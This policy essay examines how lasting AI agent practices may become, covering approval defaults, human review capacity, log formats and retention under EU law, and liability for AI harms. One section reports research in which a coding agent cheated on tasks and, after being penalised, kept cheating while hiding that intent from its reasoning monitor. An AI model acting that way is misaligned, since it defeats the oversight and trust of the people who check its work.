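Users were much less likely to keep Claude Code's old default than these. People have little reason to think about their search engine settings, but an agent that asks permission dozens of times a day keeps giving them a reason to turn the requests off. The automatic pension increases also gave people a reason to opt out, since each one took more out of their pay. Auto mode interrupts so rarely that users may never think about it, so it will probably outlast the default it replaced. However, it has been the default for only a few months, which is too short to know.

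### Settings and the people behind them

A user can switch off Claude Code's auto mode with a keystroke. An administrator can block it for a whole organisation, and Anthropic can turn it off from its servers. The healthcare company Garner Health put all 550 employees on auto mode through one central setting, and could presumably reverse that just as fast.

The setting is useful only if somebody is available to check the decisions. Suppose the insurer's agent decides 2,000 small claims a week and a person needs six minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 200 hours a week, or five full-time employees. If the former checkers have moved to other jobs, the insurer would have to recruit and train a new team. Checking a random 5% sample would take only ten hours a week.

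Anthropic's workforce is an extreme example of how quickly people can shift toward delegating. In August 2025, its engineers thought they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, according to a survey of 132 engineers described in Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that a year later, employees' agents worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they still supervised them, but less directly.

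Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for people accounts for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company. That figure alone doesn't show that human checks should be removed. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the employment study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If an idle agent costs little, a company can keep the check and accept the delay.

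A shortage of future checkers may be a bigger problem. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports the study's finding that junior staff fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all its technical employees. The company tripled in size within a year, so it may still employ more junior people than before. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found a milder decline at other companies. In 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude, people described reduced hiring but few layoffs.

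A company that stops hiring beginners may notice nothing wrong for years, because its experienced employees can still tell a bad decision from a good one. When they leave, the company will be short of people with that judgment. If its rivals also stopped training people, it won't be able to hire replacements from them.

It's less clear whether people who already have these skills lose them. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports a concern among the company's engineers that supervising AI takes technical skills that may fade in people who rely on it too much. However, when Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage, it found that heavy delegators reported learning as much as everyone else. But people are poor judges of their own decline, and Anthropic acknowledges that its data can't rule out skill erosion.

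### How long could each part last?

The five questions from the theory give little reason to expect the approval setting to lock in. An insurer gains little from choosing the same setting as other insurers, a single manager can change it, and the vendor revisits it with every product redesign. However, vendors profit from fewer interruptions, so future defaults will probably require people's approval even less often. Anthropic found that business customers using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though more productive teams may also have been quicker to adopt it.

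Work that people have organised around uninterrupted agents is harder to change. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the results in the morning. Nobody is awake to answer permission requests, so bringing them back would mean giving up the overnight work.

Losing the ability to check results is the change most likely to lock in. A software upgrade can't restore lost skills, and an insurer that pays to rebuild them when its rivals don't has higher costs than they do. The loss can also continue without any vendor defending it. The answers to the two questions added from the critics' evidence, whether people see a practice's results and whether they suffer from its mistakes, are also worrying here.

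The estimates below are rough judgements. They draw on less than a year of data about agents and on evidence from older cases, including the finding that work routines tend to become fixed within months.

| What might persist | Shaping window | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A particular approval setting | Stays open, since an administrator can change it in a day | One or two years, until the vendor changes the default again |
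| Working without approval of each action | Nearly closed for coding, perhaps one or two more years for claims and other office work | Ten years or more, partly because automatic checks work better |
| No routine check of finished results | Six to twelve months after installation, while former checkers are still nearby | Three to ten years, or until a costly error comes to light |
| Too few people able to check | Two to five years after a company stops hiring beginners | Five to fifteen years, because replacements need training and experience |

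The insurer could keep the last two windows open with about ten hours of work a week. If a junior employee checked the 5% sample alongside an experienced one, the insurer would learn how often its agent is wrong, and in a few years it would still have someone who could recognize the agent's mistakes.

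## Which records of AI activity will be kept, and will that norm last?

Most organisations will probably keep some record of what their AI agents do, because engineers need one to find faults. It's much less certain that anyone could use that record to explain a particular decision a year later. A leading open format for AI logs by default leaves out the text an agent reads and writes. EU law will require logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for some systems and not until December 2027.

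### What a useful record contains

Suppose the insurer's AI agent refuses a customer's claim for a ruined carpet. A year later, the customer complains after learning that the insurer paid a neighbour with the same policy. The insurer probably still has the claim form and the refusal letter in its claims system. But it deleted the agent's log eleven months earlier, so it can't find out why the agent treated the two claims differently.

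The table lists what the insurer would have needed. The last column shows what OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include by default. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for the data that software produces about its own operation, so that different monitoring tools can read it.

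| Part of the record | What it would show about the refused claim | In the format by default? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Whether someone had told the agent to refuse claims without receipts | No |
| Model version | Whether this was the model the insurer had tested | Yes, if available |
| Tool calls (the agent's requests to other software) | Which policy it looked up and what came back | The tool's name, but not what the agent sent or received |
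| Output | The reason the agent gave | No |
| Identity | Which agent acted, and on whose authority | The agent, but not the person who authorised it |
| Approvals | Whether anyone reviewed the refusal | No field for this |

A customer who asks for a model by name may get any of several versions. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) gives an example in which a request for OpenAI's GPT-4o goes to a version dated August 2024. OpenTelemetry therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model that replied. Even if an insurer knows the exact version, it may not be able to repeat a decision made with the model, because vendors retire old models and a model can give different answers to the same question. The insurer therefore also needs the original instructions, inputs and output.

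The approvals row matters if the insurer wants to prove that people supervised the agent. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, says evidence of oversight includes the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, what should make them intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It does not count an organisational chart as evidence. The employees who check a 5% sample of small claims could produce much of this evidence by recording each verdict under their names.

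### What the common format leaves out

OpenTelemetry leaves the text out for sensible reasons. Prompts and outputs are often long and sensitive, so storing them can be expensive or breach privacy rules, and engineers who only need response times shouldn't necessarily see customers' data. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the log. The insurer could then let its engineers read the log while restricting the text to its complaints team.

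TinyFish, which builds web agents, argues that the format suits developers looking for bugs but not auditors who need proof that somebody authorised an action. A group that works on Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, has proposed some of the missing fields. Its Kube Agentic Networking proposal would record the user who delegated authority, the agent that acted, and the result of the permission check.

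Engineers also often store only a sample of these records to save money. A one-in-twenty sample may be enough to find a slow database, but it would omit 95% of refused claims. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software that uploads the text separately should do so even if the rest of the record is left out of the sample.

The format is still easy to change. Work on it began in April 2024, and Greptime lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository, according to its *Generative AI semantic conventions*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dated the move to June 2026 and found no official release there as of August 21. There is already some inertia, though, because OpenTelemetry advises tools that use version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format until users choose the new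 one. This prevents updates from breaking dashboards, but many users will probably stay on the old format.

The content of logs matters more than their field names. An engineer could use software to convert a year of logs to new field names overnight, but couldn't restore instructions that nobody recorded. With enough money, the insurer could reverse its other choices by hiring new checkers or rebuilding its connections around another protocol. It can also start keeping fuller logs at any time, but it can't recover what it didn't record before then.

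### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 specifies the contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of hiring systems have much more freedom to decide which events are relevant.

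According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, as the software company Flux Point Studios notes. A regulator in the 2030s may therefore be able to read a system's technical documentation long after the company has deleted the logs of its activity.

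These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit tools, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The law firm CMS lists late standards and guidance among the reasons for the delay.

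Even then, these duties probably wouldn't apply to the claims agent. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), from the EU's insurance authority, explains that the Act treats insurers' AI as high-risk when they use it to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines give more detail, but they aren't binding (Lehtmets 2026, *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers*).

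For uses outside the high-risk category, EIOPA expects insurers to keep records of training data and modelling methods, in proportion to the risk. Its examples include why the insurer chose AI, who designed the model and how well it performs, but not a record of each decision. Older insurance law also requires orderly business records, which should cover the claim file but may not include the agent's log.

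For systems that must meet the six-month minimum, the value of that minimum depends on how quickly people complain. The table shows what share of complaints would arrive while the log still existed, assuming that half arrive within a certain time, half of the remainder within the same time again, and so on.

| Log kept for | If half of complaints arrive within two months | If half arrive within six months |
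| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 29% | 11% |
| Six months | 88% | 50% |
| One year | 98% | 75% |
| Two years | Almost 100% | 94% |

The legal minimum could easily become the usual retention period. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, calls it a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. Under EU privacy law, a company that keeps personal data longer must be able to justify doing so, and a period set by statute is easier to defend than one the company picked itself.

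### Two standards on the way

Standards bodies are now working out what Article 12 means in practice. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, will set out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. A European standard, EN 18229-1, refers to it and adapts it to the AI Act. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), companies that follow European standards of this kind are presumed to comply with the Act. Companies will therefore have a strong reason to log the events in the standard and little legal reason to log others.

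Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 24970* shows that the international project began in March 2024. Voting on a draft ran from November 18, 2025 to February 10, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and by June the text had reached its final draft stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives a planned European publication date of June 14, 2027, which would leave companies less than six months before the first duties apply.

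The European draft went out for comment in May 2026. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes storage and retention, privacy, and continual reassessment of which events to log. VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft also covers events that help deployers monitor a system. Reassessment could stop an early list of events from becoming permanent if companies take it seriously. Adding human approvals to the list should be much easier now than after companies have built their products around the standard.

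### The case for deleting records early

The insurer's logs may contain medical details, bank account numbers and photographs of people's homes. If the agent handles 2,000 small claims a week, a thief who copied the log would get about 8,600 claims if the insurer kept records for 30 days, 52,000 if it kept them for six months and 728,000 if it kept them for seven years. EU privacy law also requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it. Logs can reveal what employees typed and when, so managers could use them to watch staff. Customers may also be less open with an AI system if they think somebody will read the conversation years later.

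Cost is a weaker argument against keeping records at this scale. If each claim produced a megabyte of text, a year of claims would fill 104 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month in ordinary cloud storage. Searchable monitoring systems cost much more, and so does paying lawyers to read the logs in a dispute.

AI vendors often promise to delete business customers' data quickly. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for companies that connected their own software to its models let it keep content for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers could have zero retention, which meant OpenAI didn't store the content at all. Zero retention protects a company's customers from a breach at the vendor, but it also makes the company's own log the only record.

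Vendors sometimes extend retention when they have a use for the data. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train models on their chats. It said it would keep chats for five years if the user agreed and for 30 days if the user refused.

Courts can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations under the order ended on September 26. The order did not affect customers with zero retention, which gives people who worry most about privacy a good reason not to create the record at all.

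But the customer with the ruined carpet needs a record, and so does an insurer that wants to learn from its agent's mistakes. The insurer can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. Suppose the agent refuses one claim in ten. The insurer could keep full records of refusals and of a random 5% of payments for two years, and delete everything else after 30 days. It would hold about 37,500 records at any time, fewer than if it kept everything for six months, and it could still investigate a refusal from the previous year.

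### Who may read the log?

A long retention period doesn't help someone who can't get access to the logs. Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the claims agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold part of the record, and the contract determines whether the insurer can see that part, which could matter a lot in a lawsuit.

The customer's position is weaker. EIOPA expects insurers to explain on request, in simple language, how an AI system influenced a decision that materially affected the customer. Without the log, an explanation written a year later would be partly guesswork. EU privacy law also lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, which may include parts of an agent's log if the log still exists.

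### Will a model's written reasoning stay readable?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If the claims agent had written that the policy excluded floods and that a burst pipe counted as a flood, the insurer could have found the mistake quickly. But the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. The reasoning can still be useful for catching misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues studied an agent that cheated on programming tasks. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning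 and 60% when it saw only the agent's actions.

Baker and colleagues then penalised the agent during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The agent continued to cheat but learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning. A developer could therefore make the record look better while making it less informative, perhaps without meaning to.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. It raises concerns about this kind of training and about new designs in which models reason in numbers that people can't read. Later evidence was more encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and found little sign that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had made reasoning less readable.

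The insurer has almost no influence over how the developer trains the agent, and may never see the agent's full reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. The insurer should keep whatever reasoning it gets, but tool calls are a safer basis for a log because they record what the agent looked up and did, regardless of how it was trained.

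### Sixty years of cockpit recordings

Aviation has had a similar argument over retention for decades. In the mid-1960s, American regulators began to require airliners to carry cockpit voice recorders, which kept the last 30 minutes of sound and recorded over the rest. The limit suited the tape loops of the time but remained after they were replaced. Regulators raised the minimum to two hours in 2008 and gave airlines until 2012 to upgrade existing aircraft.

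Two hours was still too short for some accidents. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The plane landed safely, but nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the audio of the accident. That May, Congress passed a law that raised the minimum to 25 hours and allowed six years to upgrade existing aircraft.

The duty to record has lasted about sixty years so far, longer than either the recording medium or the retention period. Manufacturers replaced tape with memory chips, and the 30-minute minimum retention period lasted over forty years. American law partly answers pilots' concerns about privacy by barring accident investigators from publishing the sound itself, although they can publish transcripts.

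This is a single famous case, so it can't show how long logging rules usually last. Air accidents also get public attention and a professional investigation, so people notice when a recording is missing. A wrongly refused carpet claim gets neither, so a retention period too short for such claims could last even longer unquestioned.

### How long could each part last?

The estimates below are judgements. They draw on the flight recorder case and the earlier evidence about standards and laws.

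| What might persist | Shaping window | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file format and its field names | One or two more years, until a stable release | Five to fifteen years, though translation software makes this less important |
| Leaving out text by default | Stays open for any organisation that checks the setting | Five years or more, since the privacy reasons will remain |
| One company's retention period | Stays open, but a change helps only with future records | Two to five years, or until a dispute shows that it is too short |
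| The EU's six-month minimum | Easiest to change before the duties start in December 2027 | Ten to thirty years |
| Access under a contract | Each renewal | One to three years |
| Access under the law | The next few years, while regulators and courts interpret the rules | Several decades |

The estimate for the EU minimum is particularly uncertain. Laws usually last a long time, but the EU amended this one less than two years after it entered into force. Readable reasoning isn't in the table because a developer could end it with any new model.

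The company's own retention period is the easiest of these to change, but the benefit comes slowly. If the insurer switched from 30 days to two years today, its log wouldn't cover two full years until late 2028.

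## Who pays when an AI system causes harm, and how settled is the answer?

When an AI system harms a customer, the organisation using it usually has to pay first. Courts and legislators mostly agree on that. It is much less settled whether the organisation can get the money back from its vendor or its own insurance, or whether the person harmed can sue the vendor directly.

Contracts, insurance policies, court decisions and statutes all affect who pays when an AI system causes harm, and they change at different speeds. Software contracts commonly come up for renewal every one to three years, and business insurance every year. A lawsuit that sets a precedent can take five years or more, and a statute can stay in force for decades.

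Suppose an update makes the insurer's claims agent treat burst pipes as floods, which the insurer's policies exclude. Over ten weeks the agent decides 20,000 claims and wrongly refuses 400. The insurer owed those customers money anyway, so paying them late costs it little. But it also spends $200,000 reopening the files and $700,000 compensating customers whose homes suffered more damp while they waited for repairs, a total of $900,000 that it would like to recover from someone else.

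### What the vendor's contract gives back

Most AI vendors limit their total liability to a customer to 12 months of fees, according to Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*. The limit usually includes any indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses when someone else sues. If the insurer pays $150,000 a year for the agent, it can recover at most a sixth of its $900,000. It may recover nothing, because vendors often refuse to pay for indirect losses and could argue that the damp was one.

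Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI contracts with online software contracts in general, using data from the contract-rating company TermScout.

| Clause | AI vendors | Online software generally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on what the vendor owes | 88% | 81% |
| Limit on what the customer owes | 38% | 44% |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
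| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts, so the small differences may mean nothing. AI vendors appear to have taken the liability cap from ordinary software contracts, and it would probably survive even if AI became as predictable as other software. The shortage of warranties is more specific to AI, so it could disappear as customers learn what to ask for.

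Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that more deals now include accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor results, though a large law firm mostly sees customers with enough money to negotiate. A threshold for overall accuracy can also miss a high error rate among refusals. If the agent's only mistakes were the burst-pipe claims it wrongly refused, it was right 98% of the time, but if it refused one claim in ten, a fifth of its refusals were wrong.

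Smaller customers usually take the standard terms. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found that vendors consistently made users responsible for checking the output. Treude points out that these terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however little the user supervised it. Anthropic's consumer terms limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid. OpenAI offered business customers an indemnity for some claims about output, but not if they had "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features, so a delegation default can also affect who pays.

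*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the consumer terms of six chatbots. All six disclaimed any assurance about quality, even for paying users. Some of these clauses may not be enforceable in Europe, where consumer law bars unfair terms, but a business like the insurer gets much less of that protection.

Payment companies are settling a similar question for purchases, such as who pays when a shopping agent orders twelve carpets and its user asked for one. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers on October 13 that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard instead announced systems that give an approved agent its own substitute card number. Google's payment protocol, announced the same year, adds a signed record of what the user authorised.

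These systems make it easier to prove what a user agreed to, but they don't by themselves determine who pays for a misunderstanding. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card purchases to $50, but that limit may not cover the other eleven carpets, because the user did authorise the agent to buy one. Card networks could settle the matter quickly, since every bank and shop that handles their cards has to follow their rules, but this also means that any one bank would struggle to escape a poor rule.

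### Insurance companies are opting out

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions that let insurers refuse general liability claims "arising out of" generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses and would therefore include the claims agent, since it writes refusal letters.

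Insurers' AI exclusions vary in scope. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. A broader form also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, and another deals with products and completed work. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing such exclusions to using them. According to insuranceintel's *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, standard wording could make exclusion the default within a single renewal cycle.

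General liability cover wouldn't have helped much with the burst pipes anyway, because it typically excludes mistakes in professional services. The insurer would look to its own professional liability policy, which may have a separate AI exclusion. Honigman notes that technology companies' policies often exclude losses from false AI output, so a small vendor that promises an indemnity may be unable to pay it. Early figures it cites suggest that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025 and that only about half of those losses were fully covered.

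A few companies sell policies to fill the gap. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian startup Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. An underwriter pricing this cover needs to know how often the tool is normally wrong, and the insurer could establish that from its 5% sample of small claims. Honigman describes uptake of standalone AI cover as limited so far.

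The law firm Fenwick compares these exclusions to the earlier treatment of cyberattacks. Ordinary policies at first neither included nor excluded attacks, and then insurers wrote exclusions and sold separate cyber cover. Pollution exclusions have a longer history. American insurers added one to their standard liability forms in the early 1970s and a nearly complete one in the mid-1980s, which is still there some forty years later. Buyers can object when their policies come up for renewal each year, but few insurers will offer the old cover at the old price. The AI exclusions could last as long, and a growing market in separate cover would give insurers another reason to keep them.

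### The courts and the company that uses the AI

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused a refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

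The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't bind other courts, and the amount is tiny, but its reasoning was so ordinary that few judges would probably disagree. Some American states have put similar rules into statutes. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut barred employers, effective October 2026, from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

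The insurer therefore could not avoid liability by blaming its agent. It promised to pay for burst pipes, and customers can enforce that promise without proving anything about the software.

### Can the victim sue the vendor?

*Mobley v. Workday* may give the first important answer for software that helps make decisions about people. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 after being turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go forward on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, meaning it acted on their behalf. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

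More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. On November 10 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also argues that applicants had the same outcomes at the 112 employers that turned on a disputed feature as at the nearly 500 that hadn't. A hearing on both requests is due on March 9, 2027, four years after the case began.

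Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. If so, the case may depend partly on what employers and Workday chose to log. If the applicants win, vendors of similar tools could owe money to people they have no contract with, and no liability cap would cover those claims. The insurer's customers might try the same argument against the claims agent's vendor, but it may have less support in insurance law than in the federal discrimination laws, which explicitly mention employers' agents.

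Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm raise the separate question of whether a chatbot is a product that can have a design defect. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed over a teenager's suicide. The company and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle, so no higher court ruled on the case.

A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In October the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and it expects them to join the coordinated cases. A federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself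 is also going ahead, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

OpenAI denies responsibility for what users go on to do. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Rulings on these arguments could shape claims for injury and death for a long time. They would have less effect on claims for purely financial losses, such as an unpaid insurance claim, because American product liability law generally doesn't cover such losses.

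Settlements slow the development of liability rules for AI harms. A company can settle the cases it expects to lose, which avoids a precedent, and appeal the ones it expects to win. The eventual precedents may therefore come from cases that favored defendants.

### Europe makes software a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so its maker must pay for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was careful. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, and no contract clause can limit what it owes the victim. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that a manufacturer that still controls the software can also be liable for a bad update or for failing to supply a security update.

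The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. It therefore excludes the unpaid claims and the cost of reopening the files. The damp is a harder question. A customer could argue that a defective agent damaged their home, and the vendor would reply that a burst pipe did. The customer would probably lose, although the directive makes such arguments easier to bring. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult.

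The new rules apply only to products that go on the market after December 9, though a substantial update to an older product may count as a new product. One private party also can't rely on the rules against another until national legislation implements them. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

In 2022, the Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's negligent use of AI caused harm, including some financial harm that product liability leaves out. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Socialists and Greens called for a new law in October 2026, while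 the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That reply seems not to address the gap, since the AI Act regulates companies' conduct but gives a harmed person no right to compensation.

### America argues about who may make the rule

The United States has no general AI liability statute. Most cases fall under ordinary state law on contracts, negligence and products, and states have added some AI rules. For a year the federal government has been trying to override, or pre-empt, those rules with federal law or policy.

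Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal attempts to override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

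The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before a court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have made little difference, since Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the original when he signed it. Freitas-Groff's finding that narrowly passed policies often last a century is no guide to a law like this one. The legislature postponed and then replaced it before it took effect, when nobody had yet built a business or a compliance department around it.

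Congress is considering several versions of pre-emption of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, under which pre-emption would expire after three years. Their later FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep general law and rules for deployers, so a suit over the claims agent could go ahead much as before. Trahan now wants to let states keep any stronger protections, and Democrats take over the House in January. A Senate draft could affect compensation more, because it would create a duty of care for AI companies while overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

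### Airlines and websites got their rules early

In 1929, when few people had flown, the Warsaw Convention limited what an international airline owed for a passenger's death or injury to 125,000 gold francs, later worth about $8,300. In return, the airline had to pay up to that limit unless it proved it had taken all necessary measures to prevent the harm. The limit didn't apply to wilful misconduct. Supporters wanted to protect a young industry and make its liability insurable.

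Airlines and many governments, some of which owned airlines, kept defending a limit on airline liability long after the industry had matured. A protocol doubled the limit in 1955, but the United States still thought it far too low and gave notice in 1965 that it would leave the convention. The airlines then agreed among themselves to accept a limit of $75,000 on flights to, from or through the United States, and the United States withdrew its notice just before it took effect. Japanese airlines gave up their limits in 1992, and many others followed later in the decade.

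In 1999, governments adopted the Montreal Convention to replace a liability limit that had been out of date for decades. The convention came into force in 2003 and sets no overall limit for death or injury. The airline can't contest fault for roughly the first $200,000 at today's threshold, and must disprove fault to avoid paying more. Passengers still claim against the airline, and the airline still has to disprove fault, so that division of responsibility has lasted much longer than the original limit.

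Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act has changed less. Congress passed it in 1996, after a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. The law stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users write. A federal appeals court decided in 1997 that this protects a service even after someone tells it about a defamatory post, and most other courts followed. Much of the law's reach was therefore settled within two years, before the companies that would benefit most existed.

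Internet companies have defended Section 230 ever since, along with civil liberties groups that fear websites would otherwise delete anything controversial. Congress made its main exception, for sex trafficking, in 2018, after a long campaign by victims and after some large internet companies had dropped their opposition. Courts have also begun to allow some claims about how a service is designed, rather than what its users post. After thirty years the central rule is still in force. It probably doesn't cover text that a chatbot writes itself, and the two legislators who wrote the law have said that it shouldn't, so AI companies would need a new law to get similar protection.

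### Is it better to fix the rules early?

There is a good case for doing so, because an insurance company can price liability more easily under a known rule than when it has to guess. Honigman attributes the broad exclusions partly to the lack of a clear standard for judging AI risks. A rule can also help the victim. Passengers' families in 1929 gave up the chance of a large award, but they no longer had to find out why an aircraft had crashed. Someone harmed by an AI system today may have to explain how a model works when even its developer doesn't fully understand it.

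The argument against setting rules early is that they reflect early guesses about what will go wrong, and that whoever gains from them will defend them. Inflation also reduces the value of a fixed sum. At 3% a year, a limit set today would keep less than a third of its value after forty years.

Expiry dates are a less reliable safeguard against lock-in than they appear. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents and was meant to last ten years. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. A three-year pre-emption of state AI laws could also be renewed repeatedly if companies spent those years making plans that depend on it.

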